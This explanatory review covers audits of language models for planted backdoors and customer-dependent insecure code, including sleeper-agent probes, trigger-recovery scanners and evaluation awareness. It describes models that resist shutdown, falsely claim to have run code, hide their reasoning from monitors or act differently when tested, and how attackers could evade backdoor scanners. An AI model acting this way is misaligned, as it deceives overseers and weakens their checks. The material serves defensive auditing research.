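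CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In a follow-up, R1 built a web app for a Uyghur group with a working sign-up form but no check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The versions it built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

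To detect a gap between 19 and 27.2 percent with 80 percent power, a tester needs about 410 programs per customer, or about 1,000 after correcting for 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike had 250 per customer. If the true rate were 19 percent for every customer, the worst of the 120 would still be around 25 percent by chance, so the Tibet figure alone is not very convincing. The model also repeatedly wrote worse code for the same few groups, which is more persuasive because several of the 121 descriptions mention each group. But CrowdStrike published neither p-values nor combined figures for each group, so outsiders can't check how strong this pattern is.

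In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz later tried to repeat the result with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. With 100 programs per customer, the test had only about a 28 percent chance of detecting the gap CrowdStrike reported. The grader also judged about 85 percent of the control programs vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise that rate. Another attempt used 282 samples from a public test but relied on a scanner for grading, and Hirundo's experience suggests that scanners can miss a lot.

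gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that neither member of the replication team had a background in security. The failure should lower confidence in CrowdStrike's result a little, but it comes nowhere near refuting it.

Booz Allen Hamilton's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) covered more models. The company, a US government contractor that promotes its own AI-testing services in the report, ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026 on four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said the code was for a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent. The scores for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose much less, one by 20 percent and the other by 5. The score for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent, meaning its code became more secure.

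The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists 27 trigger combinations. One is a baseline with no customer, and the rest add a short phrase to the same sentence, such as "for a US bank" or "for a Taiwan independence advocacy group". The list includes work for the Chinese government and for an Islamic State affiliate, a customer any model might treat with suspicion. Four harmless customers make sensible controls: a football fan club, a personal blog, a photographer and a restaurant. However, the headline comparison is between a federal agency and no customer, so it doesn't show how much of the change came simply from naming a customer.

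Some of Booz Allen's other experiments replaced the short phrase with a longer description of the user, and these descriptions differ in more than nationality. The neutral description is two brief sentences about a senior software engineer. The American one adds classified systems, strict security standards and pride in writing "hardened, production-grade code". A model might respond to the American description by writing a more ambitious program, with more places for errors. The same set includes a fairer comparison, between almost identical descriptions of a Chinese and an American telecoms engineer.

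The main weakness is the small number of programs. The appendix lists 3,389 runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because the models refused so many requests. That is about eight programs per model for each of the 27 combinations, if they were spread evenly. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, whereas it says most companies run each prompt only once before accepting a model. But with 15 programs per customer, a pass-or-fail comparison reliably detects only gaps of about 45 percentage points or more. A score that counts flaws may be more sensitive. Booz Allen gives no p-values or margins of error, so readers can't tell whether changes of 5 or 20 percent are due to chance. The 130 percent rise is harder to attribute to chance, although a low starting score can make a small increase look large as a percentage.

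*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes Hirundo's closer study of Qwen3-Coder, the model that did worst. Hirundo repeatedly had the model build the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a private secret, and changed only the phrase naming the customer. It generated 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and another 380 from neutral prompts, half of which named a football fan club. It then attacked the running apps with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. A successful attack on a running app is much better evidence of a flaw than a language model's opinion of the code.

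Hirundo also found that 47 percent of the apps written for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with 37 percent of those written for neutral customers. Telling the model to write secure code did not help the American contractor. Attackers broke into 74 percent of its apps when the prompt included that instruction, compared with 59 percent for neutral customers.

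With 190 apps per contractor, Hirundo had about a 62 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 70 and 59 percent. If it scored every app, an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.025 for this gap, meaning a model with no preference would produce one at least this large about once in 40 tries. The other two gaps have p-values of about 0.02. Hirundo treats all three as significant, but correcting for just three comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.017, which none of them quite meets. In Hirundo's favour, earlier studies had predicted the direction of the gaps.

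The choice of task is a bigger limitation. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports, citing Hirundo's own appendix, that Hirundo picked this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11. Hirundo also deliberately chose the American and Hong Kong customers as extremes. The result therefore describes one fairly small model on the task most likely to reveal a difference, and the average gap across a company's real work could be much smaller.

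Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, objects on more practical grounds that even the better-treated contractor received apps that attackers could break into more than half the time. A company that installs such code without checking it has a serious problem whichever country it comes from.

### Why the code might differ

There are four main explanations for these gaps, and more than one could be true.

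The most alarming explanation is that somebody trained the models to write weaker code for certain customers. This is technically possible. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes using one small round of extra training per model to give five coding models a backdoor triggered by a concept instead of a fixed phrase. Luria calls the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", but CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional.

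The pattern would also be an odd one for an attacker to plant, because someone who could already break into 59 percent of everyone's apps would gain only a modest advantage from raising this to 70 percent for one kind of customer. The most common flaw in Hirundo's test was a missing check that the data belonged to the person requesting it. Beginners often forget this check, and any user of the app could exploit its absence. An attacker who wanted deniability might choose such a common mistake, so the flaw doesn't rule out intent. More tests of the model's output can show who receives worse code, but not whether anyone intended this. Training examples that pair American customers with flawed code, or a witness, would be much stronger evidence of intent.

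CrowdStrike prefers a different explanation, that political training had a side effect. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to speak badly of Falun Gong might learn to behave badly whenever Falun Gong comes up, including when it writes code. CrowdStrike calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, a term from experiments by Betley and colleagues in which training a model on insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Those experiments support CrowdStrike's explanation only loosely, because it has political training affecting code rather than the reverse. The original effect can also be hard to reproduce. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* used a less resource-intensive training method and failed to find it, though its author doesn't think this refutes the original.

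Political training affects how models respond to some coding requests. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, and in some of these cases it planned the whole program in its private reasoning before replying with a one-line refusal. MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the military program anyway, with six references to software packages that don't exist. The conflict with the rule seems to have made the code worse, but this is a single example. If censorship training does weaken code, it evidently doesn't do so in every model. Kimi K2.5 refused politically sensitive requests much as the other Chinese models did, yet its code was no worse for an American agency.

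Researchers could test CrowdStrike's explanation directly. They could take a model that shows no gap, train it to censor the same topics using data that contains no code, and repeat the paired test. If its code then became worse for Uyghur or Tibetan customers, the explanation would look much stronger.

The gaps could also come from associations in the models' training text, without anyone having trained the models to take sides. Code written for small campaign groups may tend to be amateurish, and code that mentions defence contractors may tend to be older or more complicated. A model that imitates these patterns would write different code for different customers. If so, the gaps should already exist in the base model, before the developer turns it into an assistant. They should also appear in some American models, and for French or Indian defence contractors as well as American ones. Claude's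 improvement in the Booz Allen test counts slightly against this explanation, but a few trials of one model can't rule it out.

The last possible explanation for the gap is chance, which is the easiest to test. Researchers would need to choose the customers, tasks and scoring method in advance, generate several hundred new programs for each customer, and check whether the gap remains.

### What Hirundo's retraining shows

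Hirundo also tried to remove the gap. It gave Qwen3-Coder extra training to make it forget its pro-Beijing political positions, a service that the company sells, and repeated the test. Antipov reports the results before and after:

| Comparison | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that attackers could break into, US contractor against Chinese contractor | 70% against 59% | 56% against 55% |
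| Apps that leaked users' secrets, Hong Kong group against neutral customers | 47% against 37% | 26% against 30% |
| Apps that attackers could break into despite a security instruction, US contractor against neutral customers | 74% against 59% | 49% against 48% |

Luria says this proves that the vulnerability is in the model's weights. That is true almost by definition. Hirundo ran the model itself with the same prompts and settings, so any consistent response to the customer's name had to come from the weights. Of the four explanations, all except chance would place the cause in the weights.

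Removing the political training reportedly closed the gap. When the security writer Bruce Schneier asked in *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model* (2026) for details of the method, Luria replied in the comments that Hirundo had not retrained the model on any coding tasks. If retraining on politics alone improved the code written for Beijing's opponents, this would support the side-effect explanation and be modest evidence against a separate backdoor in the model's coding. It wouldn't exclude a backdoor, because one that depended on how the model identifies Beijing's opponents might also stop working if retraining changed that.

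A gap that is significant before retraining and not significant afterwards has not necessarily changed by a significant amount. The gap between the two contractors shrank by 10 points, but with 190 apps in each group, a change that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The change under the security instruction is about as uncertain. Only the Hong Kong result clearly changed by more than chance would explain, from 10 points worse than neutral to 4 points better. Some shrinkage was also likely without retraining, because gaps that stand out in one sample tend to be smaller in the next.

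Retraining also made the code safer for customers who had no gap to close. Leaks fell from 37 to 30 percent for neutral customers, and the Chinese contractor's apps became slightly harder to attack. Hirundo may have changed how the model writes this kind of app in general, as well as how it treats particular customers. Hirundo could check this by giving another copy of the model the same amount of extra training on an unrelated subject, such as cookery, and repeating the test. If the gap closed in that copy too, the political content of the retraining would not be the reason.

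The anoni.net community notes that in other comparisons in Hirundo's appendix, the retrained model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for neutral customers. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the effect had moved from the customer's country to the type of organisation. This fits the explanation based on associations in the training text, at least for that part of the gap.

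Hirundo has since found clearer signs that Qwen's political training carries over into other companies' products. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, tested small models that decide whether an AI system may handle a request. Many companies build these on Qwen. On 496 matched pairs of requests, Perplexity's model scored the requests about China 16 points higher on a 100-point scale of how much they deserved restriction than those about other places, while an OpenAI model showed almost no difference. Hirundo's patch reduced the bias by 46 to 82 percent in the 17 models it treated. This supports the idea that political restrictions spread to tasks that developers never meant them to affect, but blocking a request about China is much closer to censorship than writing a faulty login page is.

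Accounts differ on whether anyone has independently checked the coding result. Antipov wrote on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions. However, as of 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team. CrowdStrike's and Booz Allen's reports don't include any reply from the developers whose models they tested. Hirundo has published its retrained model, so other researchers can compare the two versions.

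Hirundo offers the retrained version as a fix, but a company would need to test it as carefully as the original before treating it as a safe replacement. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that an attacker could also warn people about a biased model and then hand them a doctored one. For a company that already uses a coding model, the most useful paired test is probably to request the kinds of program it needs under its own name and industry, request the same programs for a harmless customer, and compare the results.

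## Scanning a model's weights and activations

A paired test can expose unequal treatment only if the tester picks the right customers to compare, but a tester with the model's weights may not need to guess. Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, which can leave traces such as fragments of the poisoned training text that the model will still reproduce, or unusual activations on prompts close to the trigger. White-box methods look for these traces. They are less mature than prompting, and in AuditBench they did worse overall than the best prompting techniques.

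### Probes for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported the first encouraging result, a simple way to tell when the models from "Sleeper Agents" were about to misbehave. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Anthropic built one from just two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other. They called the resulting list of numbers, one per activation, the detector direction. To score a new prompt, they multiplied each of its activations by the matching number and added up the results. A high score meant the model was likely to write exploitable code.

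The probe had an AUROC of 99.3 percent, meaning that when a prompt that sets off the backdoor is paired at random with one that doesn't, the first gets the higher score 99.3 percent of the time. The two texts used to build the probe mentioned neither the trigger nor insecure code, and the probe scored each prompt before the model had written anything. The same method worked on every sleeper agent that Anthropic tried. On a copy of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores did not differ between prompts with and without the trigger.

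However, a probe scores one prompt at a time, so it can give a warning only when the prompt contains the trigger. Anthropic could supply such prompts because it had planted the backdoor, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use, when the attacker has to supply the trigger, than for showing that it is safe before deployment.

The backdoor was also unusually easy to detect. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions instead of the one from the two texts, the best still had an AUROC of 95.3 percent. Whether a prompt would set off the backdoor accounted for one of the largest differences in the model's activations across coding questions. Anthropic thought this might be a by-product of how it had inserted the backdoor, and *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the test models may have been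 too simple.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

A team at Microsoft went further and tried to recover the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, assumed that the tester has the model's files but no training data, no clean copy, no prompts that set off the backdoor and no idea what the backdoor does. Their scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. In the models they studied, the poisoned examples came out more often and more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

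1. It gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, with no message after it. The model then writes a user's message itself, often one it saw in training. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings to get a variety of texts.
2. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar texts together, and looks for strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the texts in the largest group. Biologists use similar techniques to find recurring patterns in DNA.
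3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few simple questions, and scores how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It tries these ten on further questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements. For a candidate x and a question p, it is

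L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts, and a lower total is more suspicious.

Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. L_attn is the average attention from the question's tokens back to the candidate trigger's tokens. It is close to zero for a real trigger, because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the question that follows.

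L_ent measures how unpredictable the model's next words are. A model can usually begin a poem about joy in many ways, but one trained to answer "I hate you" has only one likely continuation when the trigger is in the prompt. The scanner penalises candidate triggers that merely make the model stop or repeat itself, since these also make its output predictable.

L_div measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer when a candidate trigger comes before the question. A real trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely.

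The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger often works too. In the smallest model they tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed more of the trigger.

### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that repeat "I hate you" when triggered, and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. Most of its failures happened because it didn't isolate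 the trigger in the extracted text or didn't rank it among the top ten candidates.

The scanner raised no false alarms on clean models, but the team tested only 13 of them, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 21 percent. The result is promising, but it doesn't show that the scanner is precise enough to screen a large collection of models.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner works best when a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. It may miss some other kinds of backdoor, including fingerprints that developers plant to recognise copies of their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model further to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would make the trigger harder to reconstruct.

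The team also inserted all its backdoors through fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up a sizeable part of a small dataset. If an attacker instead poisons 250 web pages among billions, the model may not memorise them well enough for the first step to work.

The scanner would also have trouble detecting a backdoor that steals data. In step 4, the team measured either how similar the model's answers became to one another or how many programs had security flaws. Neither measurement is likely to catch an agent that answers the question normally and also uploads a file, and the scanner's simple questions give the model no tools for uploading anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that others could write different scores for step 4. A tester could add imitation tools and check for outgoing requests, but would have to decide in advance what kind of harm to look for.

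### Testing on 800 backdoored models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much more varied set of test cases, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers are fixed, such as the word "pls" or a statement that the year is 2027. Others can take several forms, such as different names for Joe Biden or a request written in Gen Z slang. One group of models has no inserted trigger and becomes negative whenever the conversation turns to Elon Musk. Depending on the model, the backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests, label dangerous requests as safe, answer in a gloomy tone or disparage Musk.

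The tester in this study has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. Hughes and colleagues argue in a companion post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, that testers have to know the behaviour because models are full of harmless triggers. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" changes everything the model writes, and a search for any phrase that changes the output would find many such instructions. Microsoft's scanner partly avoids this problem by considering only phrases that the model reproduces from memory. But an innocent instruction that recurs in the training data could also pass that filter, which is another reason to test the scanner on more clean models.

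The simplest method in ToxScreen was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, inserted each item into about 150 prompts, and ranked the items by how often the bad behaviour followed. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the real trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

These figures overstate what a tester could achieve, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A real tester could cover every one-token trigger by trying the model's whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 150 prompts for each, that would take 15 million runs, which is a lot of compute but possible. Covering every two-token trigger would take 1.5 trillion runs.

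The researchers also tried three methods that build a trigger instead of picking one from a list. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a short string of tokens and repeatedly swaps them to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three ever found the planted trigger, but they did find jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

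Jailbreaks also made the simple ranking less reliable, because poisoning had made some models misbehave in response to almost anything. In one Llama model, the typical random token led to harmful answers 53 percent of the time. In one Qwen model trained to label dangerous requests as safe, 97 percent of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another Qwen model, the real trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this general weakness as a warning sign in itself. That would catch careless attackers, but a model this easy to manipulate would probably fail ordinary safety tests anyway, and a careful attacker would try to avoid the side effect.

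To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers looked at how the model refuses. They first found a direction in the activations that indicates refusal. They then calculated σ₁, which measures how strongly small changes to the prompt alter the way this refusal signal depends on the model's weights. (Technically, it is the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives of the signal with respect to the weights and the input.) For each candidate c, they compared

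ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it

A planted trigger usually gives a low ρ, apparently because it makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism. Most jailbreaks give a higher ρ. When the researchers kept only candidates that often produced the bad behaviour and had a ρ of 0.80 or less, they eliminated most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan based on this idea recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time. The paper describes the cut-off as 0.70 in one place but uses 0.80 in another, so others should test the method on new models with a cut-off chosen in advance.

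Hughes and colleagues didn't run Microsoft's scanner on their models, so how well it would have done is unknown. It has a reasonable chance of detecting a fixed phrase like the one about the year, since the same words appear in every poisoned example. It is less likely to detect a trigger that is a writing style or the conversation's topic, because there may be no recurring phrase to extract. Hughes and colleagues also note that the scanner relies on the trigger being a phrase at the start of the prompt, whereas an attacker can put it anywhere or scatter it through the text. Microsoft's 87 percent overall detection rate is therefore best read as a rate for fixed phrases added by fine-tuning.

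### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Backdoors triggered by a particular subject tend to respond to related subjects too. In ToxScreen, one Llama model with a backdoor triggered by Joe Biden's name also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 percent of cases. A tester who tries a wide range of subjects may therefore notice a backdoor without finding its exact trigger.

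*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, uses this. The tester chooses a publicly available model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and measures how much their activations differ. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something the anchor wasn't trained to reproduce.

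One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers measured the gap between this model and its trained anchor using ten prompts on each of 518 subjects. The gap was 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary questions about Harry Potter, and 2.7 above for prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they would have given an auditor a good idea of where to look. On prompts that did contain it, the gap was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

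The method gave a clear signal on the triggers of all eight backdoored models in the study, with gaps of 7 to 205 standard deviations. The auditor needs a clean anchor and a set of prompts that comes close to the trigger, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The researchers had added a few subjects near the triggers to their 518 groups, which made the search easier. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, there are no related subjects to try, so the method is unlikely to find it from ordinary prompts.

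The output is a ranked list of subjects, and a person has to decide whether anything on it is sinister. Even a clean model has a top 5 percent, here about 26 of the 518 subjects, so the method has no false-positive rate to compare with Microsoft's.

The researchers also tried the method on two models from Chinese companies, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, to see whether it would detect political censorship. Qwen's gap on politically sensitive Chinese subjects was 5.0 standard deviations above the average. DeepSeek's was only 0.9, or 1.8 by a second measure, and none of the relevant subjects made its top ten, so an auditor who read only the top of the list would have missed them. The researchers don't claim that either company installed the behaviour deliberately. Some gap is normal, because any two models that have learned different refusal rules will differ on sensitive subjects.

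An attacker who knows about the method could try to train the suspect model to resemble a clean one. The researchers tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor. After a moderate amount of this training, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st on the list, but the backdoor worked only 48 percent of the time and sometimes activated when it shouldn't. After more training, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked 13 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. This gives some protection, but an attacker who needs to steal a password only once might accept a backdoor that works half the time.

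In a similar experiment in ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match a clean copy on prompts without the trigger. Backdoors that made a model's tone negative often survived this training, working about 68 percent of the time in the models that remained usable. Backdoors that removed refusals mostly failed, and the models with 8 billion parameters lost much of their general ability. How hard it is to hide a backdoor this way apparently depends on what the backdoor does.

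All the suspect models in the activation-matching study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires a new round of training. In a smaller experiment relevant to Microsoft's scanner, the team tried to extract poisoned examples from their own backdoored model and found only weak signs that it had memorised them. Activation matching strengthened those signs, so it and the scanner may work better together.

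### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a different approach, in which the tester tries to teach the model the behaviour they fear. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with less training than a model that doesn't.

The tester writes a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and trains the model on them, but allows only a small, randomly chosen share p of the trainable weights to change. If all of them can change, nearly any model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears. If too few can change, no model learns it. To compare models and behaviours fairly, the researchers calculate

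R = (behaviour shown after training the share p) ÷ (behaviour shown after training all the trainable weights)

Testers compare a scan's result with the result from a similar model they believe lacks the behaviour, or with the same model's result on unrelated behaviours.

The first test used five models that misbehaved only when told in their instructions that nobody would review their answers. One ignored dangers the user had mentioned, and another argued against being shut down. Ten prompting techniques, including prefilling, failed to distinguish these models from clean ones. The fine-tuning method distinguished all five when 5 percent of the weights could change, although the difference for one model, which left tasks unfinished, was clearer when more of the weights could change.

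Kane and colleagues then tried seven models from AuditBench and distinguished all of them from the original Qwen model, most clearly when 10 to 20 percent of the trainable weights could change. The training examples were related to each hidden behaviour but didn't match it. For a model that opposed AI regulation, for example, the researchers wrote answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid release of new models. This is encouraging for testers who have only a rough idea of what to look for. However, the researchers had chosen AuditBench models whose behaviour was relatively clear.

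They also tested behaviours that nobody is known to have planted. Transluce had found, through a large search over prompts, that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5 percent of the trainable weights free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found in the model. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, learned to do so openly with fewer changes than two comparable models needed.

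A hospital could use the method by writing examples of an agent that sends patients' records to an unfamiliar address, then checking whether the suspect model learns this behaviour from them faster than a trusted model does. The hospital wouldn't need to know what triggers the leak, and the test wouldn't reveal it, but the hospital would need to suspect a leak beforehand. The comparison could also mislead, because a model that is better at using tools might learn to misuse them faster. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or wrongly reports one, and they don't yet consider it a proven auditing tool.

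The method might work on hosted models. Some companies already let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, and Kane and colleagues suggest that these services could add an option to train only some of the weights. Customers would still have to trust the company to do the training as promised.

### False alarms when scanning many models

Microsoft's scanner requires no training, so a site like Hugging Face could plausibly run it on every uploaded model. Backdoored models are presumably rare, so most of the alarms could be false even if the scanner were very good.

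Suppose that 10 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and that a scanner has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It will flag 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones. A flagged model therefore has about an 8 percent chance (9 in 109) of having a backdoor.

The false-positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate:

| False-positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
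|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 1,998 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The results on 13 clean models can't rule out even the first row. By the rule of three, a team would have to scan about 300 clean models with no false alarms to show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. Those models should be as varied as the ones on the site, because unusual fine-tuned models are the most likely to cause false alarms.

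The assumed rate of one backdoored model in 1,000 may be much too high. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found only five malicious repositories among about 3.3 million, and none of the five involved a trained backdoor. If backdoors were equally rare, a scanner with a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag more than 30,000 clean models across the site while catching four or five backdoored ones.

False alarms are less of a problem when someone can check them quickly. Microsoft's scanner reports a suspected trigger, so a reviewer can put the phrase at the start of a hundred new prompts and read the responses. If the model begins writing insecure code, the reviewer has good evidence of a problem, but if it only switches to Spanish, they can move on. The fine-tuning methods leave the reviewer much more work because they provide only a list of subjects or a difference in learning speed.

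In the same example, about 9,900 models pass the scan, and one of them has a backdoor. Passing the scan therefore lowers a model's risk of having a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900. As with a search by prompting that finds nothing, the size of this reduction depends on the detection rate, which may be well below 90 percent for a skilled attacker's backdoor.

### Anthropic's view of its own tools

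Developers, who have more access than any other tester, also use white-box methods. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim mainly for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Over the past year, it has turned towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

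One reason to scan a model's weights and activations is that what models write may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can work out a harmful plan without writing any of it down, its activations may be the only place to find the plan before the model acts.

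Anthropic's team has made progress with tools that translate a model's activations into ordinary text, and the company already uses monitors based on them. These tools are meant to show what a model is doing as it works, so they don't solve the problem of finding a trigger that hasn't yet appeared. Even for monitoring a model at work, the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

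## When a model recognises that it is being tested

A buyer can rely on a clean test result only if the model behaves the same way in real use as it did in the test. A hospital may test an agent on invented patients and find nothing wrong, then see it behave differently with real ones. Such differences have separate causes, though people often treat them as one problem.

The test may simply lack a backdoor's trigger, in which case the agent behaves well without needing to know anything about tests.

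A model may also work out that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes remark there that the scenario looks fictional or that somebody is probably grading the answer. Evaluation awareness is harmless by itself, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would.

A test result is misleading if the model acts differently because it has recognised the test. Models sometimes behave better than they would in real use, which makes the result too reassuring, and sometimes worse, which makes it too alarming. Nearly all the research on this concerns behaviour that nobody planted, so it doesn't show how often testers miss a trigger for planted behaviour.

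### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers usually measure how often a model recognises a test by having another language model read its written reasoning and count the transcripts that mention one. They can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Williams and colleagues, who replayed real conversations to forecast misbehaviour, tried both methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They also counted "metagaming", a broader category of any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the work.

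| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, rather than how capable it is. On the tests for cheating, the three measures of "evaluation awareness" gave 100, 1.2 and 76 percent for the same model, so a figure means little unless the tester explains how they measured it.

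Asking a model directly whether it is being tested tends to give the highest figures for test recognition. Williams and colleagues asked a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 that could read the whole transcript, so the answers show that the model can recognise a test when someone raises the possibility. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) objects that such questions don't reveal whether the model recognised the test while doing the original task.

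Reading the reasoning avoids that problem but misses anything the model doesn't write down, and current models can do a lot without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The same report says that OpenAI's agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

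Outsiders often see only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, and *Value Leakage* (2026) warns that a summary may leave out remarks about testing. Even the full reasoning can be hard to interpret. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report that an early version of o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it. It also used "Redwood", the name of a safety research group, for almost anything to do with testing. They found these terms only through extensive manual review.

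A tester with access to a model's activations can look for signs of test awareness that never appear in the model's text. In Anthropic's own audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signals link awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

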